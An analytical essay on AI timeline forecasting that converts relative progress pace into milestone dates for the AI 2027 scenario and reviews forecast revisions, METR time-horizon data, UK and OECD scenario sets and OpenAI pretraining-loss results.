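Relative pace turns an observed delay into a new arrival date. Suppose a scenario starts at date *S* and reaches a milestone at date *M*. If real progress runs at a fraction *p* of the scenario's speed, the same distance takes (*M* − *S*)/*p*, and the milestone arrives at

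*S* + (*M* − *S*)/*p*.

The AI Futures Project starts the clock for *AI 2027* at 2025.25, the beginning of April 2025, and puts the Automated Coder at 2027.0. At 75% of the story's speed, the date becomes

2025.25 + 1.75/0.75 = 2027.58,

or about the start of August 2027, which the project calls mid-2027. At 60% it becomes 2028.17, or early 2028. The table applies the same formula to two other milestones.

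| Relative pace | Automated Coder | Superhuman coder | Superintelligence (race) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | January 2027 | March 2027 | December 2027 |
| 90% | March 2027 | May 2027 | March 2028 |
| 75% | August 2027 | October 2027 | October 2028 |
| 60% | March 2028 | June 2028 | September 2029 |

A slower pace also lengthens the takeoff. The 11 months between the Automated Coder and superintelligence become nearly 15 months at 75% of the scenario's pace and more than 18 at 60%. Moving every AI milestone back by a year, by contrast, would not change the takeoff's length.

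The formula assumes that the ratio stays constant. By August 2026, 16 months had passed, so at 75% of the story's pace the world had made 12 months of the story's progress and had nine months left before the Automated Coder. If progress then sped up to match the story's pace, the milestone would arrive in May 2027 instead of August.

Ratios calculated early are also sensitive to small errors. Redwood Research judged that in October 2025 the world was about where the story had been in June. Taken literally, that is two months of progress in the six months since April, or a relative pace of one third. An error of two months in that judgement would be enough to double the ratio.

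### Grading *AI 2027*

*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) compared the scenario's figures for 2025 with events and estimated that progress was moving at roughly 65% of the scenario's pace. Weighting each category of prediction equally gave 58–66%, whereas weighting each prediction equally gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%.

Averaging over predictions and averaging over categories give different results when some categories have more predictions than others. Suppose four benchmark predictions are each at 90% and the only prediction about coding uplift is at 30%. The average over predictions is 78%, but the average over categories is 60%. Lifland and Kokotajlo preferred to average over categories. The formula dates the Automated Coder to April 2028 at 58% and to May 2027 at 84%, so the choice of average moves the date by almost a year.

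The estimate rose to about 75% in July 2026, after more data came in. In August the AI Futures Project gave a range of roughly 70–90%, again depending on which measures it used and how it averaged them. It had dropped the benchmark predictions for mid-2025 and the computing predictions for late 2025 because they were old, and it left out the computing budget of DeepCent, the story's leading Chinese company, for lack of data. It also now estimated AI's speed-up of software research separately for public models and for those that companies use internally. Part of the change since February may therefore come from changes in what the project counted.

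The speed-up of research scored far below the other measures, partly because the project had lowered its estimate of how much AI was already speeding up research when the scenario began. That part of the gap reflects a lower starting point, not slower progress since then.

Suppose progress starts three months behind a scenario and then matches its pace. After a year, it has covered nine months of the scenario, so a grader reports 75%. The formula then delays the Automated Coder by seven months, although it would arrive only three months late. A grader can avoid this error by measuring progress between two later dates, but then has less data.

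### Misses that a ratio can't capture

The project thought the story's chapter on early 2026, "Coding Automation", was very close to events, but the next one, "China Wakes Up", was not. In that chapter, China's leader begins to nationalise AI research in mid-2026. By August the project had seen no sign that the Communist Party had merged the country's AI efforts or heavily prioritised acquiring chips.

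At a relative pace of 75%, an event in July 2026 moves to December 2026. But slower technical progress would not make a government act in that particular month, and it might never act. The chapter's technical claims about China did better. In the story, Chinese models are about six months behind the best American ones, and the project estimated the real gap at about seven months. The project also still considered 12% a reasonable estimate of China's share of computing power.

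The project's largest error was in predicting public attention to AI. The survey it used as a measure showed no increase, but the forecasters thought that people were paying much more attention than a year earlier and wondered whether they had chosen a poor measure. They may be right, but forecasters who work on AI all day are poor judges of how much everyone else thinks about it. Attention also has little direct effect on how fast AI improves, so the low score is a poor reason to expect the Automated Coder later.

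Security is also hard to place on a timeline. In the scenario, OpenBrain can protect itself against criminal hackers and disgruntled employees by mid-2026. The project doubted that Anthropic or OpenAI deserved the same rating, because neither was secure against its own AI agents. But AI agents hardly fit the rating scale, which describes human attackers, and the companies might rate higher on a narrower test of whether anyone could steal a model's weights.

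### The dispute over the title

Many readers took the title *AI 2027* as a confident prediction, but 2027 was closer to the authors' most likely year than to their median. In January 2026 the Guardian, the Independent, the Washington Post and the Daily Mirror reported that Kokotajlo had pushed back the date. The AI Futures Project replied in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* that the newspapers had compared figures of different kinds.

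The papers had compared the old most likely year with the date the new model gives when every parameter is set to its median, which can differ considerably from the median of many simulations. Some of the dates they attributed to Kokotajlo also came from Lifland's parameters, which the forecasting website used by default.

The choice of comparison makes a large difference. The table uses Kokotajlo's forecasts for AGI and, when a forecast gives only a year, treats it as the middle of that year.

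| Comparison | April 2025 | January 2026 | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most likely year with most likely year | 2027 | 2028 | 1 year |
| Median with median | 2028 | December 2030 | About 2.5 years |
| Most likely year with median | 2027 | December 2030 | About 3.5 years |

The papers were right that the forecast had moved later, but the mixed comparison exaggerated the change. The project accepted that the mistake was easy to make, since it hadn't prominently displayed its old medians or its new most likely year. It had also put its least cautious figure in the title.

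### Later, then earlier

The median dates moved later throughout 2025, partly because of criticism of the timeline model behind *AI 2027*. In a long critique published that year, the blogger titotal mainly challenged the model's assumption that each doubling of the time horizon takes less time than the one before. titotal argued that this assumption had little support in theory or past data, and that it largely fixed the arrival date regardless of the model's starting horizon. The OECD's accelerated curve has the same property.

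Lifland and Kokotajlo discussed the critique with titotal and corrected parts of the model. In July 2025 Lifland moved his median forecast for AGI from 2031 to 2033, partly because of the corrections and partly because of evidence that AI was slowing some programmers down. But the team kept the idea that doublings get shorter, and Lifland now thinks this is more likely than he did before.

Lifland had also never relied on the model's output alone. The model gave December 2028 for the superhuman coder, but Lifland's own median was 2030, to allow for undiscovered mistakes. In August 2026 Lifland thought 2030 looked like the better of the two. That is a reasonable defence of the forecast, but it means accepting much of titotal's case against the model.

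In 2026 the dates moved earlier again. The table shows each forecaster's median for the Automated Coder.

| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 |

The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) explains the April change mainly by new data from METR. Kokotajlo's estimate of the time horizon's current doubling time fell from 5.5 months to four, and Lifland's fell to 4.5. Kokotajlo was also impressed by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and lowered his requirement for an Automated Coder from an 80% time horizon of three years to one year. At four months per doubling, the lower requirement alone brings the date forward by about six months.

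New evidence moved Kokotajlo's and Lifland's median forecasts for the Automated Coder in the same direction, but the medians stayed about two years apart. The two forecasters disagreed most about how late it might arrive. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* gives 80% ranges of January 2027 to April 2030 for Kokotajlo and June 2027 to October 2070 for Lifland, so their earliest dates are five months apart and their latest dates are about 40 years apart.

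### The November reversal

The forecasts moved again three months later, when Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) reported in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that every author now expected a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed development. In August, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given that only a 50% chance before 2029. The update also put the chance of TED-AI arriving before 2028 at 35–65%.

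Lifland and colleagues relied mainly on METR's estimate that Anthropic was making progress at about twice its historical rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues took this to mean that AI alone had sped up progress by a factor of 1.7, which put the world five months ahead of *AI 2027* on that measure. Even Kokotajlo's version of the model had given less than a 4% chance of an effect that large by November.

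In August, the speed-up of research was among the measures furthest behind the scenario, but in November a closely related measure was ahead of it. AI improved in between, but such a large swing in three months also shows how uncertain these estimates are. If the true figure is near the bottom of METR's range, the five-month lead probably disappears.

Outsiders can't check the estimate properly. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Lifland and colleagues also tried methods that depend less on it. For example, extending the trend in the speed-up that employees report gives mid-2028 as the date for a Superhuman AI Researcher.

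Another plausible explanation gives AI a much smaller role. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (a thread begun in 2024), the blogger nostalgebraist points out that OpenAI's scores on Epoch AI's index began rising about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models. Anthropic's scores did the same in late 2025. Each company sped up once, so Anthropic may simply have started training reasoning models at large scale later.

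The two explanations lead to very different forecasts. If AI caused the acceleration, better AI should cause more of it, and a relative pace from early 2026 is far too low for 2027. If Anthropic was catching up on a known method, its progress should continue at the new rate without accelerating further. Another year of index scores should help distinguish the two explanations.

### The UK's two sets

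The Government Office for Science did not give its scenarios month-by-month dates, so nobody can calculate a relative pace for them. But its two sets of scenarios for 2030, written in 2023 and 2026, can be compared with each other.

The lowest capability level is much higher in the 2026 set than in the 2023 set. In the 2023 set, it belongs to a scenario called AI Disappoints, in which the most advanced AI of 2030 is only slightly more capable than the systems of 2023. In the 2026 set, it means AI that is substantially better than the systems of 2026 and writes nearly all code.

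AI progress outpaced the 2023 version long before 2030. Models that reason at length before answering were already on sale when the government published the set in April 2025, so its slowest branch was probably out of date by the time most people could read it.

The 2026 team was therefore right to raise the lowest level. Its slow scenario for 2030 describes more capable AI than many people in 2023 would have expected from a fast one. Both sets include a slow scenario for 2030, so someone who compared only the labels might conclude that little had changed. Raising the lowest level also removed the possibility that progress nearly stops, which could still happen from a higher starting point.

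### The OECD's overtaken plateau

The OECD's stalled curve has a ceiling of 274 minutes for software tasks, twice GPT-5's 137. That ceiling was meant to hold until 2030, but the METR figure that the UK report cites for February 2026 was already 12 hours.

The two figures measure nearly the same thing. Both are METR's 50% horizons, which mainly cover software tasks and are measured by how long the tasks take people. The main difference is that METR enlarged its task set in January 2026, so the 12-hour figure comes from a newer version of the test.

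AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026), an interview from the start of January, gives an earlier measurement for Claude Opus 4.5, a horizon of 4 hours 50 minutes. That is only 16 minutes above the OECD's ceiling, well within METR's margins of error, but it shows that AI had already completed the one doubling that the stalled class allows. The timing is unsurprising, because the interview also reports that horizons for recent models double about every 3.5 months. At that rate, one doubling from GPT-5 takes until late November 2025.

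The 12-hour figure is also uncertain, but the true value is probably above the ceiling. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty about how long people need for each task. A systematic error in those times could make the horizons wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Dividing 12 hours by 2.3 gives 5.2 hours, which is above the ceiling.

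A systematic error of that kind would also affect GPT-5's horizon, so the comparison between the two models should be more reliable than either figure alone. The increase from 137 minutes to 12 hours is 2.4 doublings, more than twice what the stalled class allows by 2030. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version of the reanalysis.

The stalled class's ceiling has therefore proved too low, at least for software. Its description of AI that does tasks of a few hours with a lot of human support could still be accurate for other kinds of work. Driving, for example, has had little time to leave its starting level, because its horizon doubles only about every 20 months. Software progress could also still stall, but at a horizon of 12 hours or more. The idea of a stall remains usable, but the class needs a new starting level.

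### A break in pretraining loss

In November 2026 OpenAI published data on pretraining loss, which none of these scenario sets uses. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts unseen text after only the first stage of training, so a lower loss is better. Researchers often express it as log-perplexity.

*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis for METR, uses OpenAI's results for 13 of its models, all tested on code from the company's own codebase. It fits one straight line to the results up to February 2026 and another to those after it. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year on the first line and 0.156 a year on the second, or 7.1 times as fast. If these are natural logarithms, perplexity fell by about 2% a year on the first line and 14% a year on the second.

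OpenAI's data are fairly strong evidence against one reason AI might plateau. People who expected AI to stall often argued that pretraining had run out of gains, and Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, reads the data as showing that it hasn't. The data are much weaker evidence that AI as a whole is improving faster, because loss and capability don't always improve together. AI became far more capable in the almost three years between the releases of GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, but Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that the two models had similar losses.

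Most of that improvement came after pretraining, from reinforcement learning and the move to reasoning models. Kaplan (2026) stresses in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that pretraining loss doesn't reflect reinforcement learning at all. If capabilities could rise quickly while loss stayed flat, loss could also drop sharply without capabilities rising any faster than before.

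So far that seems to be what happened. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), neither Epoch AI's index nor METR's capability index shows a break at the same time. As a possible explanation, three METR researchers suggest that models also differ in how well they use a long written answer to work through a problem, a skill that raises benchmark scores but that loss doesn't measure.

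The figure of seven also depends on the slow years before the break. gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved the problem and applied the accumulated research all at once. In that case, the steep line mostly shows OpenAI catching up and should flatten after a few models. Anthropic's loss curve, which Kaplan published in December, gives this view some support. Techkoll reports that Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but less clearly, perhaps because it had kept falling in earlier years. The two companies used different test data, so only the shapes of their curves are comparable. Techkoll also reports that METR puts OpenAI's acceleration at four to ten times, depending on how one fits the lines.

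A planner can turn this into rough probabilities for the OECD's four classes. In the table, the starting probabilities and the chance of seeing such a break in each class are invented. The last column is the product of the two, rescaled to total 100%.

| Class | Before the data | Chance of such a break | After the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stalls | 10% | 10% | 3% |
| Slows | 20% | 20% | 10% |
| Continues | 40% | 40% | 41% |
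| Accelerates | 30% | 60% | 46% |

With these inputs, the stalled class loses about three quarters of its probability, while the accelerated class becomes only slightly more probable than the continued one. Someone convinced by gw's explanation would set the last two chances equal, and the data would then not favour acceleration over continued progress. A similar break in the capability indices would justify a much larger change, because those indices measure what the finished models can do.
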